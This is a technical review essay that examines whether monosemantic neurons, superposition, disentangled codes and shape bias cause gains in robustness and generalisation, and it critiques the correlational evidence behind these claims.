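In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued that monosemantic features make image classifiers more robust. They first trained an 18-layer network, without labels, to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image. They then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its features, using labels some of which were wrong.

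Two methods made the features more monosemantic. One kept the features from going negative while the network was training. The other passed the finished features through a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations using only a few active units at a time. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Features | Correct labels | 50% wrong labels | 90% wrong labels |
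|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 56.4% | 34.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 66.2% | 59.7% | 45.9% |
| Non-negative | 66.7% | 62.3% | 48.1% |

Both methods also raised accuracy on noisy images. This seems to conflict with Leavitt and Morcos, who made networks more robust to corruption by lowering class selectivity. Zhang and colleagues score a neuron's monosemanticity by the share of its activating images that belong to the most common class. This measures class selectivity, so a neuron that detects curves would score badly. But Zhang and colleagues compared only the features that feed the classifier, whereas Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity throughout the network.

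It is also doubtful that monosemantic neurons caused the gain. Rotating the features would make the neurons polysemantic, but a linear classifier that starts with zero weights and learns by plain gradient descent would still make exactly the same predictions. In that setting, the gain must come from something else about the features, such as how far apart they place the classes. Researchers could test this by rotating the non-negative features and retraining the classifier.

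Zhang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of feature in a toy model with 40 concepts and 20 dimensions. Features in superposition gave better accuracy without noise because they retained more concepts, but monosemantic features did better when the inputs were noisy or 90% of the labels were wrong.

The researchers also fine-tuned the chat model Llama-2-7B with and without a non-negativity constraint on the update. After training on a sentiment task, the average harmfulness score was 3.53 with the constraint and 7.90 without it. After training on general instructions, the scores were almost equal, at 6.04 and 6.12. The researchers measured how sparse the update's activations were but did not measure whether its neurons were monosemantic.

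### Inhibiting monosemantic neurons

Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, proposed that larger models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. They found that switching off a neuron for French increased the loss on French text less in larger Pythia models than in smaller ones. This is weak evidence, since a larger model may have more neurons that can process French.

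Identifying every neuron's feature during training would be slow, so they used a score based only on how unusual an activation is:

$$\phi(z) = \frac{(z - \bar{z})^2}{S^2}$$

Here z is the neuron's current activation, z̄ is its average and S² is its variance. A neuron that is usually quiet and occasionally very active gets high scores. This could be a neuron that responds only to French, or one that responds to French, chess and postcodes, as long as all three are rare.

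During training, Wang and colleagues replaced each of the highest-scoring activations with its neuron's average, so that later layers could not use them. Replacement alone can make the neuron respond even more strongly, because the training signal pushes it to restore the missing activation. They therefore reversed the signal to that neuron, which pushes its activation towards the average.

The table compares this method with two simpler replacements, one that sends the neuron no training signal and one that sends the ordinary signal. The GLUE scores are for BERT. Swin-T, Swin-S and Swin-B are image transformers of increasing size, tested on ImageNet. The last column gives the average change in the monosemanticity score after one update to Swin-B.

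| Training | GLUE | Swin-T | Swin-S | Swin-B | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.6 | 80.9% | 83.2% | 85.1% | −0.003% |
| Replacement, no signal | 79.6 | 81.0% | 83.4% | 84.6% | +0.017% |
| Replacement, ordinary signal | 79.8 | 81.0% | 83.4% | 85.1% | +0.044% |
| Replacement, reversed signal | 80.2 | 81.1% | 83.4% | 85.1% | −0.013% |

The simple replacements raised the monosemanticity score, yet on the two smaller image models they performed almost as well as the reversed version, so lower monosemanticity is a poor explanation for the gains on images. All three methods remove information from some activations during training, much as dropout does, and that may be enough to improve performance. The reversed version had a clearer lead on GLUE. Tuning it over 25 settings raised the GLUE score to 80.5 and Swin-B's accuracy to 85.2%, but the study's significance tests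 compare these tuned versions with ordinary networks, not with the simple replacements.

The manipulation check is also weak, because it measures the change in the score after one update, which doesn't show how monosemantic the finished network was. Wang and colleagues attribute the tiny size of that change to the low learning rate, which is plausible.

### The case for encouraging them

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, replied that monosemanticity has no clear relation to model size. By a measure calculated from a neuron's weights and bias, Pythia-410M was more monosemantic than Pythia-6.9B, but Pythia-1B was less so than Pythia-1.4B.

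They then tried to encourage monosemanticity during preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. They added a regularizer that penalises correlated activations:

$$L_{dec} = \lVert zz^{T} - I \rVert_F^2$$

Here z holds the activations and I is the identity matrix, so the penalty is zero when the activations are uncorrelated. GPT-3.5 judged whether the models' outputs met the researchers' criteria. For base Llama-2-7B, the score rose from 44 to 56 on a toxicity test and from 11.1 to 22.2 on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For Llama-3-8B, the toxicity score rose only from 56 to 57, and an L1 penalty on activations reached 58.

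Activations can be uncorrelated without being monosemantic. Rotating the neurons changes what each one responds to but leaves this penalty unchanged. Yan and colleagues also found that the regularizer slowed overfitting, which could explain the better scores even if monosemanticity didn't change.

### How both sides can report gains

The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) says it is unsettled whether to inhibit or encourage monosemanticity. One reason is that the two sides measure different things. Suppose two neurons have activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) on four inputs. No activation is more than one standard deviation from its neuron's average, so Wang and colleagues' score is low. But no two inputs produce similar activations, so Yan and colleagues' measure, which compares activations across inputs, is high. A training method could therefore lower one measure and raise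 the other.

Both sides also intervened mostly during fine-tuning, when a model can easily overfit a small dataset and many regularizers help. A fairer comparison would apply both interventions to Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks, where the features are known. Researchers could then count the monosemantic neurons directly and see whether either intervention changes the number.

### Superposition and model width

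Other evidence comes from changing superposition itself. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied how it affects the benefit of making a model wider. Their toy network compresses n features into m numbers and then reconstructs them:

$$h = W^{T}x, \qquad y = \text{ReLU}(Wh + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each row of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. The row's length is near 1 if the network has stored the feature and near 0 if it has dropped it.

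Liu and colleagues used weight decay to control superposition. Positive decay shrinks the rows, so the network keeps only the most common features. Their "negative decay" pulls every row towards a length of 1, so the network stores nearly all the features in overlapping directions. In the main comparison, with 10,240 features, they set decay to 0.1 for weak superposition and −1 for strong.

With weak superposition, the loss comes mainly from dropped features. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, and the network stores only the m most common features, then

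$$L \propto \sum_{i>m} \frac{1}{i^{\alpha}} \propto \frac{1}{m^{\alpha-1}}$$

With strong superposition, the loss comes mainly from overlap between features. When many directions share m dimensions, their squared overlaps are typically about 1/m, so the loss is also proportional to 1/m. For α = 1.2, doubling m would lower the loss by about 13% with weak superposition but halve it with strong superposition. The 1/m pattern held for many frequency distributions, although the loss fell faster when a few features were much more common than the rest.

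Networks with stronger superposition had lower loss at equal width. Liu and colleagues found strong superposition and similar scaling in four families of language models, but they didn't retrain those models with less superposition, so the evidence from those models is correlational.

Positive weight decay could raise the loss by weakening stored features as well as by dropping others. For example, if a feature occurs alone and its row has length 0.9, the network reconstructs it at 0.9², or 81% of its true size (ignoring the bias). The weakening appears to have little effect here, because the measured loss was only slightly higher than the loss expected from dropped features alone.

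Negative decay is a less natural intervention. It adds a penalty on the squared difference between each row's length and 1, so it directly trains the lengths that Liu and colleagues use to measure superposition. The overlap between directions is a better check because the penalty doesn't target it. In networks trained with negative decay, the overlaps of strongly stored features shrank with width, as expected from the geometry.

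In a full language model, weight decay would also change attention and how much the model memorises. To test the account there, researchers would need to control the overlap between stored features while leaving the rest of training unchanged.

The toy result is about superposition and provides little evidence about individual neurons, because rotating the m numbers would not change the loss. It is compatible with Jermyn and colleagues' findings. Sharing dimensions between features lowers the loss when there are more features than dimensions, while monosemantic neurons raise it little or not at all when there are enough neurons for the features.

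### Readable concepts in larger language models

Newer designs make models easier to interpret without giving each concept its own neuron. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) cites bilinear layers, which drop the nonlinearity that ordinary neurons apply. Researchers can tell how a bilinear layer's inputs interact from its weights alone, and language models with these layers perform about as well as ordinary ones.

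In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built labelled concepts into Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that generates text by filling in masked tokens. They compiled more than 33,000 concepts and trained an annotator that labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them. Between the transformer and its output layer, they added a module that represents each concept as a direction. The concepts' contributions to a token's score are summed, so researchers can calculate exactly how much each concept raised or lowered the score. They can also strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

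To measure how much the module reduces performance, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it over a thousandfold range of compute. They tested both models that fill in masked tokens and models that predict the next token. They report a small reduction that stayed constant as scale increased. The module makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. That gap reflects differences in compute and training data as well as the module, so the comparison of models with and without the module is better evidence of its effect on performance.

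Larger models also predicted the labelled concepts more accurately and relied on them for more of their output. Better prediction alone would not show that a model had become easier to understand, because training explicitly rewards it. The share of output that depends on the concepts is more informative, because the model also has a channel for information the labels don't cover. Like normalization after SoLU, this channel could carry features that people can't read. Testing how well the model predicts text without the labelled concepts would show how much it can do with that channel alone.

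## Disentangled representations

Steerling-8B learned concepts that people had chosen and labelled in advance. Disentanglement research usually has the more ambitious aim of getting a network to discover the separate factors behind its data by itself and encode each one in its own part of the representation. Researchers have trained thousands of networks with varying degrees of disentanglement, but most of their conclusions about its benefits rest on correlations across those networks.

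### One number for each factor

Computer-generated images might each show one object and differ only in its shape, colour and position. A network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, its code. The code is disentangled if one number changes only with shape, another only with colour and a third only with position. In an entangled code, recolouring the object might change all three numbers, even if the code contains just as much information.

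A disentangled number differs slightly from a monosemantic neuron. For example, a disentangled number for colour takes different values for red, green and blue, whereas a monosemantic neuron might respond only to red.

Disentanglement could plausibly help with later tasks. A classifier that sorts objects by colour could use one number and ignore the others, so it might need fewer examples. It might also correctly classify combinations it has never seen, such as a blue square when all the squares in training were red.

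### The β-VAE loss

Most of these experiments use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image into a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the code. The VAE then draws each number at random from that range, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from the result. The β-VAE adds an adjustable weight, β, to the usual loss:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] + \beta\, D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

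Here x is the image, z is the code, and q(z|x) is the distribution over codes that the encoder gives for that image. The first term is the reconstruction error, which is large when the decoder gives the true image a low probability. The second term measures how far q(z|x) is from p(z), a fixed distribution in which the numbers in the code are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An ordinary VAE has β = 1.

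For a single number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the second term is

$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

If a number has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image, its penalty is zero, but it carries no information about the image. A more precise number, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, has a penalty of 2.3, which is multiplied by β. At β = 1, encoding it lowers the total loss if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than 2.3. At β = 8, the reduction has to be more than 18.

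Averaged over all the images, the penalty has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{KL} = I(x;z) + TC(z) + \sum_j D_{KL}\left(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\right)$$

I(x;z) is the information that the code carries about the image. TC(z), the total correlation, measures how much the numbers in the code depend on one another. The last part measures how far the overall distribution of each number is from the fixed distribution. Raising β therefore discourages dependence between the numbers, which is meant to separate the factors, but it also discourages keeping information about the image. This loss is a side effect in the sense of the earlier causal formula. The FactorVAE variant avoids part of the problem by adding a penalty on total correlation alone.

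### Scores that can disagree

To measure disentanglement, researchers need to know the true factors, so they mostly use artificial images. For the FactorVAE score, they generate batches of images that share one factor, such as colour, and find the number in the code that varies least within each batch. The score is high if the position of that number in the code reliably predicts the shared factor.

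Another score, the mutual information gap (MIG), compares the two numbers that carry the most information about a factor. If there are four equally common colours, colour contains 2 bits of information. If one number carries 1.8 of those bits and the next best carries 0.2, the gap for colour is (1.8 − 0.2)/2, or 0.8.

If two numbers both encode colour completely and respond to nothing else, the gap for colour is zero, but the FactorVAE score can be perfect because neither number mixes colour with another factor. This can matter in practice, because some factors, such as an object's rotation, may be easier to describe with two numbers than with one.

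### Factors that images cannot identify

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) ran the first very large test in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets, with six regularization strengths and 50 seeds for each combination. Five of the six disentanglement scores they compared were correlated, but the strength of the correlation depended on the dataset.

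Locatello and colleagues also proved that no method can learn to disentangle from unlabelled data without additional assumptions. For example, suppose the horizontal and vertical positions of a dot, h and v, vary independently and follow the same bell curve. The two diagonal positions, (h + v)/√2 and (h − v)/√2, are then also independent and follow the same bell curve. A code made of the diagonal positions explains the images as well as a code made of h and v, so you can't tell from the images which pair is the "true" one. They proved that infinitely many such alternatives exist whenever there are at least two independent, continuously varying factors, and that each alternative mixes all the factors completely. A method can succeed only if its built-in assumptions happen to suit the data, or if it gets extra information, such as labels or pairs of images that share some factors.

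The training interventions also only partly controlled disentanglement. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores on average, and method and regularization strength together explained 59%. Locatello and colleagues attributed the rest to the random seed. A model trained with a poor regularization strength and a lucky seed often scored higher than one trained with a good strength and an unlucky seed.

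A manipulation check also showed that, in most methods, stronger regularization made the numbers in the randomly drawn codes less correlated with each other, as intended, but made the numbers in the encoder's means more correlated. After training, researchers normally use those means, rather than the random codes, as the representation for later tasks.

### Learning from fewer examples

Locatello and colleagues then tested whether disentangled codes let a classifier learn the factors from fewer examples. They divided its accuracy after 100 labelled examples by its accuracy after 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. They cautioned that their models had not reliably learned disentangled codes, so better disentangled codes might still help.

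This ratio is also an awkward measure of usefulness because it doesn't reflect absolute accuracy. A classifier that scores 30% with either number of examples has a perfect ratio of 1, while one that improves from 80% to 95% has a ratio of 0.84. A newer paper, *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026), reports that classifiers using its codes kept 89.0% of their full accuracy with only 100 labels, compared with 86.3% for a competing method. These figures don't show which method's classifiers were more accurate.

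*Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) reports a more positive result on a harder task, solving puzzles like those in human intelligence tests. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. The pictures in each row share one, two or three factors, such as colour and shape, and the network has to choose the missing picture from six options. The researchers trained 360 encoders and then 3,600 reasoning networks that used the encoders' codes.

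Reasoning networks learned faster from codes with higher disentanglement scores, particularly higher FactorVAE scores. The correlation was strong for up to 20,000 training steps but had largely disappeared by 100,000. Each step used 32 new puzzles, so even the first 20,000 steps used 640,000 puzzles. Late in training, the encoder's reconstruction error predicted accuracy better than disentanglement did.

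*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment with encoders trained on pairs of images that shared some of their factors, and again found a benefit only early in training. But the encoder's reconstruction loss was the measure that predicted faster learning. An encoder with a low loss may be more disentangled, or it may just keep more information about the image.

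### Transfer to new colours and real photographs

A disentangled code might also help a network transfer what it has learned to unfamiliar images. Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues tested this in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (2020), using a million simulated images of a robot finger and a cube. They trained 1,080 β-VAEs, some on single images and others on pairs that differed in only one factor. Only the models trained on pairs became highly disentangled.

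They then trained predictors to read factors such as the finger's joint angles from the codes. In one test, the predictors were trained only on images with red cubes and tested on seven other colours, which the encoder had seen. Predictors using more disentangled codes tended to make smaller errors, with a strong correlation for decision trees and a mild one for neural networks.

The benefit was much smaller when the encoder itself was given images unlike those it was trained on. Disentanglement was only weakly related to the error for unfamiliar cube colours, and almost unrelated to it for photographs of the real robot. Adding noise to the encoder's training images helped significantly in these tests. So disentanglement seemed to help a predictor use a code that already worked, but did little to help the encoder handle new kinds of image.

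### New combinations of familiar factors

In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) left some combinations of factors out of training and tested whether autoencoders could reconstruct images with those combinations. In the easiest test, they divided each of five factors into three ranges and removed one of the resulting 243 combinations. In a harder test, they removed every image of a square on the right but kept squares on the left and other shapes on the right.

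They trained ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs with β at 8 and 12, and three versions of FactorVAE, with three seeds each. All passed the easiest test and failed the harder one, regardless of how disentangled they were. The more entangled networks tended to draw a blob in the right place, while the more disentangled ones drew a shape they had already seen there. Raising β to 12 also had the expected side effect that the networks often drew small ellipses as circles.

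Montero and colleagues then removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true factors as its code. This is close to a hard intervention, because they set the amount of disentanglement directly. The decoder had a lower average reconstruction error on new combinations than the other networks, but it still failed to draw the missing combination. So a disentangled code is not sufficient for this kind of generalization, though the lower error suggests that it helps somewhat.

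The decoder fails because nothing in its training forces it to treat the factors separately. It was trained on squares on the left and hearts on the right, and many functions that fit those images give the wrong result for a square on the right. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) supports this explanation. Even when networks received fully disentangled inputs, their later layers memorised the training images and overlaid them when they had to produce a new combination.

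Classifiers may do better than decoders because they don't have to generate images. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) compared classifiers trained on separated codes with classifiers trained on entangled ones. Those trained on separated codes generalised better, and their advantage grew in a harder test, where they scored 0.987 after only 100 training examples (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the separated codes emerged from training on several tasks, which may have improved the codes in other ways. These results make a benefit from disentanglement plausible again but don't establish it, and *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the relationship between disentanglement and generalization to new combinations as unclear.

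### Changing the settings but correlating the scores

Apart from the decoder experiment, most of this evidence is correlational. The researchers intervened on the method, the regularization strength and the seed, but they then pooled the resulting models and correlated a disentanglement score with an outcome. Anything else that varied between the models could have produced any correlation they found.

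An obvious possible explanation is how much information the code keeps. Suppose three encoders have disentanglement scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the factors can be read from their codes with 80%, 90% and 95% accuracy. If a reasoning network's success depends only on how well it can read the factors, its accuracy will still rise with the disentanglement score. Dittadi and colleagues' results allow for this explanation, because among their encoders trained on pairs, the more disentangled ones also reconstructed images better. Locatello and colleagues had warned that disentanglement scores might partly measure information.

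### Informativeness as a rival explanation

Nai, Wen and colleagues examined this rival explanation with the same kind of puzzle in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks* (2024). They trained 360 VAEs with various disentanglement penalties and 360 encoders with BYOL, a method that teaches a network to produce similar codes for two altered copies of an image. BYOL doesn't encourage disentanglement. For each encoder, they trained five transformers and five WReNs, the type of reasoning network van Steenkiste and colleagues had used, making 7,200 reasoning networks in total.

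The best BYOL codes did better than the best VAE codes on both datasets, although they were much less disentangled. With WReN on images of coloured 3D shapes, the best BYOL encoder reached 87.1% with a disentanglement score of 0.13, and the best VAE reached 84.8% with a score of 0.60. With transformers on a set of flat shapes, the best BYOL encoder reached 78.1% and the best VAE 66.4%. BYOL also learned about as fast as the VAEs. These results refute the claim that a network needs a disentangled code to do well on these puzzles. They don't show that entanglement helps, because BYOL's codes contained 32 to 256 numbers, while 10 is standard for the VAEs.

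Nai and colleagues then looked for a better predictor of success. They measured informativeness by how accurately a linear classifier could predict the factors from the code. The table gives the rank correlations of informativeness and two disentanglement scores with WReN's accuracy on the 3D shapes.

| Encoders | Measure | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
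| VAEs | Informativeness | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| VAEs | FactorVAE score | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| VAEs | MIG | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| BYOL | Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| BYOL | FactorVAE score | −0.36 | −0.37 | −0.32 | −0.33 |
| BYOL | MIG | −0.59 | −0.55 | −0.45 | −0.39 |

Among the VAEs, the FactorVAE score correlated with informativeness (0.65), but MIG did not (0.06). Of the two, the FactorVAE score was also the one that predicted reasoning, as one would expect if informativeness explained the result.

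For a more direct test, Nai and colleagues compared each VAE's disentanglement score with the average score of the five VAEs closest to it in informativeness. After 1,000 steps, being more disentangled than these neighbours was still associated with slightly better reasoning, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.28 for the six scores. After 5,000 steps, the correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.10. They concluded that disentanglement brings only a small benefit at the start of training.

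However, this comparison may underestimate the benefit of disentanglement, because "informativeness" here means how well a linear classifier can read the factors from a code, not how much information the code contains. When Nai and colleagues replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network, it read the factors very well from all the codes, with little difference in accuracy between them. The codes therefore seem to have contained similar information about the factors and differed mainly in how easily a linear classifier could extract it. If disentangling a code can make extraction easier, then comparing only codes that are equally easy to read hides part of the benefit.

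The choice of measure also somewhat favoured their explanation. They tried two kinds of linear classifier and used the one that was more accurate and whose accuracy correlated better with reasoning. Their evidence for informativeness is itself a correlation across trained models, so an encoder that learned well in general might produce codes that are both easy to read and useful for puzzles, without one causing the other.

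### Rotating a disentangled code

A better design would change disentanglement while keeping the information fixed. One way is to rotate a finished disentangled code z, as suggested earlier for monosemantic features, by multiplying it by a rotation matrix R:

$$z' = Rz, \qquad z = R^{T}z'$$

The second equation recovers the original code exactly, so the rotation loses no information. Unlike the earlier mixing of two selective units, it also doesn't amplify noise when a later layer reverses it. The factors remain just as easy for a linear classifier to read, because rotating its weights w along with the code gives the same output:

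$$(Rw)^{T}(Rz) = w^{T}z$$

Rotating the codes removes only the match between single numbers and single factors. Researchers would then train identical reasoning networks on the original and the rotated codes. If the networks trained on rotated codes learned more slowly, giving each factor its own number would be beneficial in itself. If both learned equally fast, the earlier correlations must have come from something that rotation preserves, such as how easy the factors are to read.

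Rotating codes that were already entangled would make the test more convincing. This should make no difference, so any effect would reveal a problem with the procedure. Rotating by intermediate angles would also help, by showing whether performance falls gradually as the factors mix.

The result would depend on what kind of model uses the code. A decision tree tests one number at a time. It might separate red objects from blue ones with one test in a disentangled code, but could need many tests to approximate the same boundary after a rotation. Trees should therefore do worse on rotated codes. This fits the stronger correlation that Dittadi and colleagues found with trees, and is another reason for caution about the 2026 result on learning from 100 labels, which also used trees.

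By contrast, a fully connected network that starts with weights drawn from a bell curve and learns by plain gradient descent should do equally well on average with either code. Every rotation of its first-layer weights is equally likely at the start, so the original axes give it no advantage. Many networks learn with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, and this could give the original axes an advantage. If so, a benefit in those networks would come from the combination of code and optimizer.

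Newer methods have also moved away from giving each factor its own number. *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products* (2024) spreads every factor across the whole code. With an encoder trained for only 100 steps, accuracy on the reasoning puzzles was 80.0%, compared with 63.1% for the best competing method. The method changes much more than how the factors are arranged, so it can't replace the rotation test.

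*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that if a model generalises to new combinations of factors, each factor must make its own additive contribution to the model's code, at right angles to the contributions of the others. Rotating the whole code preserves this structure. If the result is right, a model that generalises therefore needs a separate direction for each factor, but it doesn't need to store each factor in a separate coordinate of the code.

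## Separating the property from the training change: shape bias, input gradients and controls

Few changes to training isolate a property as well as rotating a finished code does, so researchers can easily attribute an effect to the property when something else caused it. The best-documented case involves shape bias, an image classifier's tendency to rely on an object's shape rather than its surface texture.

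### Shape bias and stylised photographs

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images in which the two cues conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They counted how often an answer matched the shape and how often it matched the texture:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{shape}}{N_{shape} + N_{texture}}$$

People scored 96%, and an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 22%.

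To raise shape bias, Geirhos and colleagues redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This keeps most outlines but replaces the texture, so texture no longer indicates the class. They confirmed this with a network that uses only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The right class was among its top five predictions for 70% of ordinary photographs but only 10% of stylised ones.

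A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised images had a shape bias of 81%. It also performed better than the ordinary network on every distortion except blur in laboratory tests by Geirhos and colleagues. They attributed this to its shape-based representation, since noise, rain and snow disturb textures more than outlines.

Their results on a broader set of 15 corruptions already gave some reason for doubt. Lower corruption error is better.

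| Training images | Accuracy on clean images | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Stylised | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary only | 76.7% | 73.8 |

The network trained only on stylised images had a shape bias of 81%, yet it was no more robust here than the ordinary one. But it was also 16 points less accurate on clean images, which could have hidden a benefit to robustness.

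### Separating edges from style

Stylising images makes texture useless as a cue, but it also shows the network much more varied images, which might improve robustness whatever cue the network uses. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated these effects in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* by using edge maps, black-and-white outlines that remove texture without adding any variety of style.

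They trained 18-layer ResNets on 20 ImageNet classes, first on the altered images and then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean images, so differences in clean accuracy can't explain the results. The table shows answer counts on 100 conflict images, and the shape bias column is calculated from those counts using the formula above.

| Altered images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
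|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 0.22 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 0.94 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 0.75 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 0.90 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 0.93 | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 0.63 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. Adding painting styles to the edge maps raised that accuracy by almost 10 points. Blending the stylised edges with natural photographs more than halved the number of shape answers, yet produced the most robust network. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the variation in style improves robustness and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. They found a similar pattern in other architectures and with 200 classes. Styles taken from other photographs worked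 nearly as well as those from paintings.

The networks' ranking by shape bias depends on the measure. Mummadi and colleagues counted shape answers, which ranks the edge-map network above the one trained on stylised photographs. The ratio of shape to texture answers reverses that order, because the stylised network gives hardly any texture answers. They also cut images into a four-by-four grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys shape but keeps local texture. The edge-map network's accuracy fell further (to 28%, against 36% for the stylised network), which supports the ranking by count. The argument doesn't depend on this ranking, because the edge-map network had far more shape bias than the ordinary one by either measure and was no more robust.

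Edge maps might have hidden a benefit of shape by harming robustness in some other way. If shape answers explained the whole gain from stylised photographs, each extra shape answer would add about 0.56 points of robustness, and edge maps should have added nearly 20 points. Robustness instead fell by 2.7 points, so a side effect would have to remove about 22 points without changing clean accuracy, which is hard to believe. A small benefit of shape, offset by a small side effect, remains possible.

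### Later tests of shape bias

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. Networks with more shape bias were less accurate on ordinary images. In most of the networks, the only other relationship was a moderate one between shape bias and recognising objects in sketches, cartoons and similar images.

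Networks trained on attacked images (adversarial training) showed a different pattern. Their performance rose and then fell as shape bias increased, and they resisted attack best at a shape bias of about 0.5. These correlations show that shape bias is a poor general guide to robustness, but they can't show that it has no effect, because the training methods being compared differ in many ways.

Researchers have also questioned how shape bias is measured. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture and colour one at a time and found that ordinary convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape. This is compatible with the texture bias found using conflict images. As *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) explains, those images show which cue a network follows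 when shape and texture disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also gives examples of flawed conflict images, in which the supposed texture contains recognisable outlines.

Mummadi and colleagues took an ordinary network and used stylised images to retrain only the numbers that scale and shift its normalised activations. Shape answers rose from 63 to 130 out of 400, although the feature detectors stayed the same. Training on stylised images may therefore change how much networks rely on shape more than how well they detect it.

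*Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) still uses the original explanation, citing the link between shape bias and robustness to suggest that shape information improves performance on unfamiliar images. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes a training method that imitates how infants' sharpness of vision, contrast sensitivity and colour vision develop. In tests of all seven combinations of these components, contrast sensitivity alone raised shape bias as much as the full method. These tests identify the component that changes shape bias, but that component could also affect robustness directly.

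### Training for meaningful gradients

The stylised images changed shape bias indirectly, whereas research on input gradients has used losses that target the property itself. Changing an image along the input gradient, the direction that most raises a classifier's score for "horse", makes the image grainy if the classifier is ordinary, but more like a horse if it was adversarially trained. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) also found such perceptually aligned gradients in networks made robust by another method. But the correlation doesn't show whether aligned gradients contribute to robustness or merely accompany it.

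Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained for the gradients without using any attacked images:

$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda \sum_{y} \left(1 - \cos\left(\nabla_x f_y(x),\ g_y(x)\right)\right)$$

L_CE is the usual cross-entropy, f_y(x) is the network's score for class y on image x, and g_y(x) is the target direction for the gradient. The cosine is 1 when the two directions agree. It ignores the gradient's length, which matters because penalizing length is already known to improve robustness.

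The simplest target pointed from the image towards one arbitrary training image of class y. Another pointed towards the average image of the class. The most elaborate came from a diffusion model, an image generator that can estimate how to make an image more typical of a class. The table shows results for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 under two attacks, one that limits the total change to the image and one that limits the change to each pixel.

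| Training | Clean images | Limit on total change | Limit per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial training (total change) | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |

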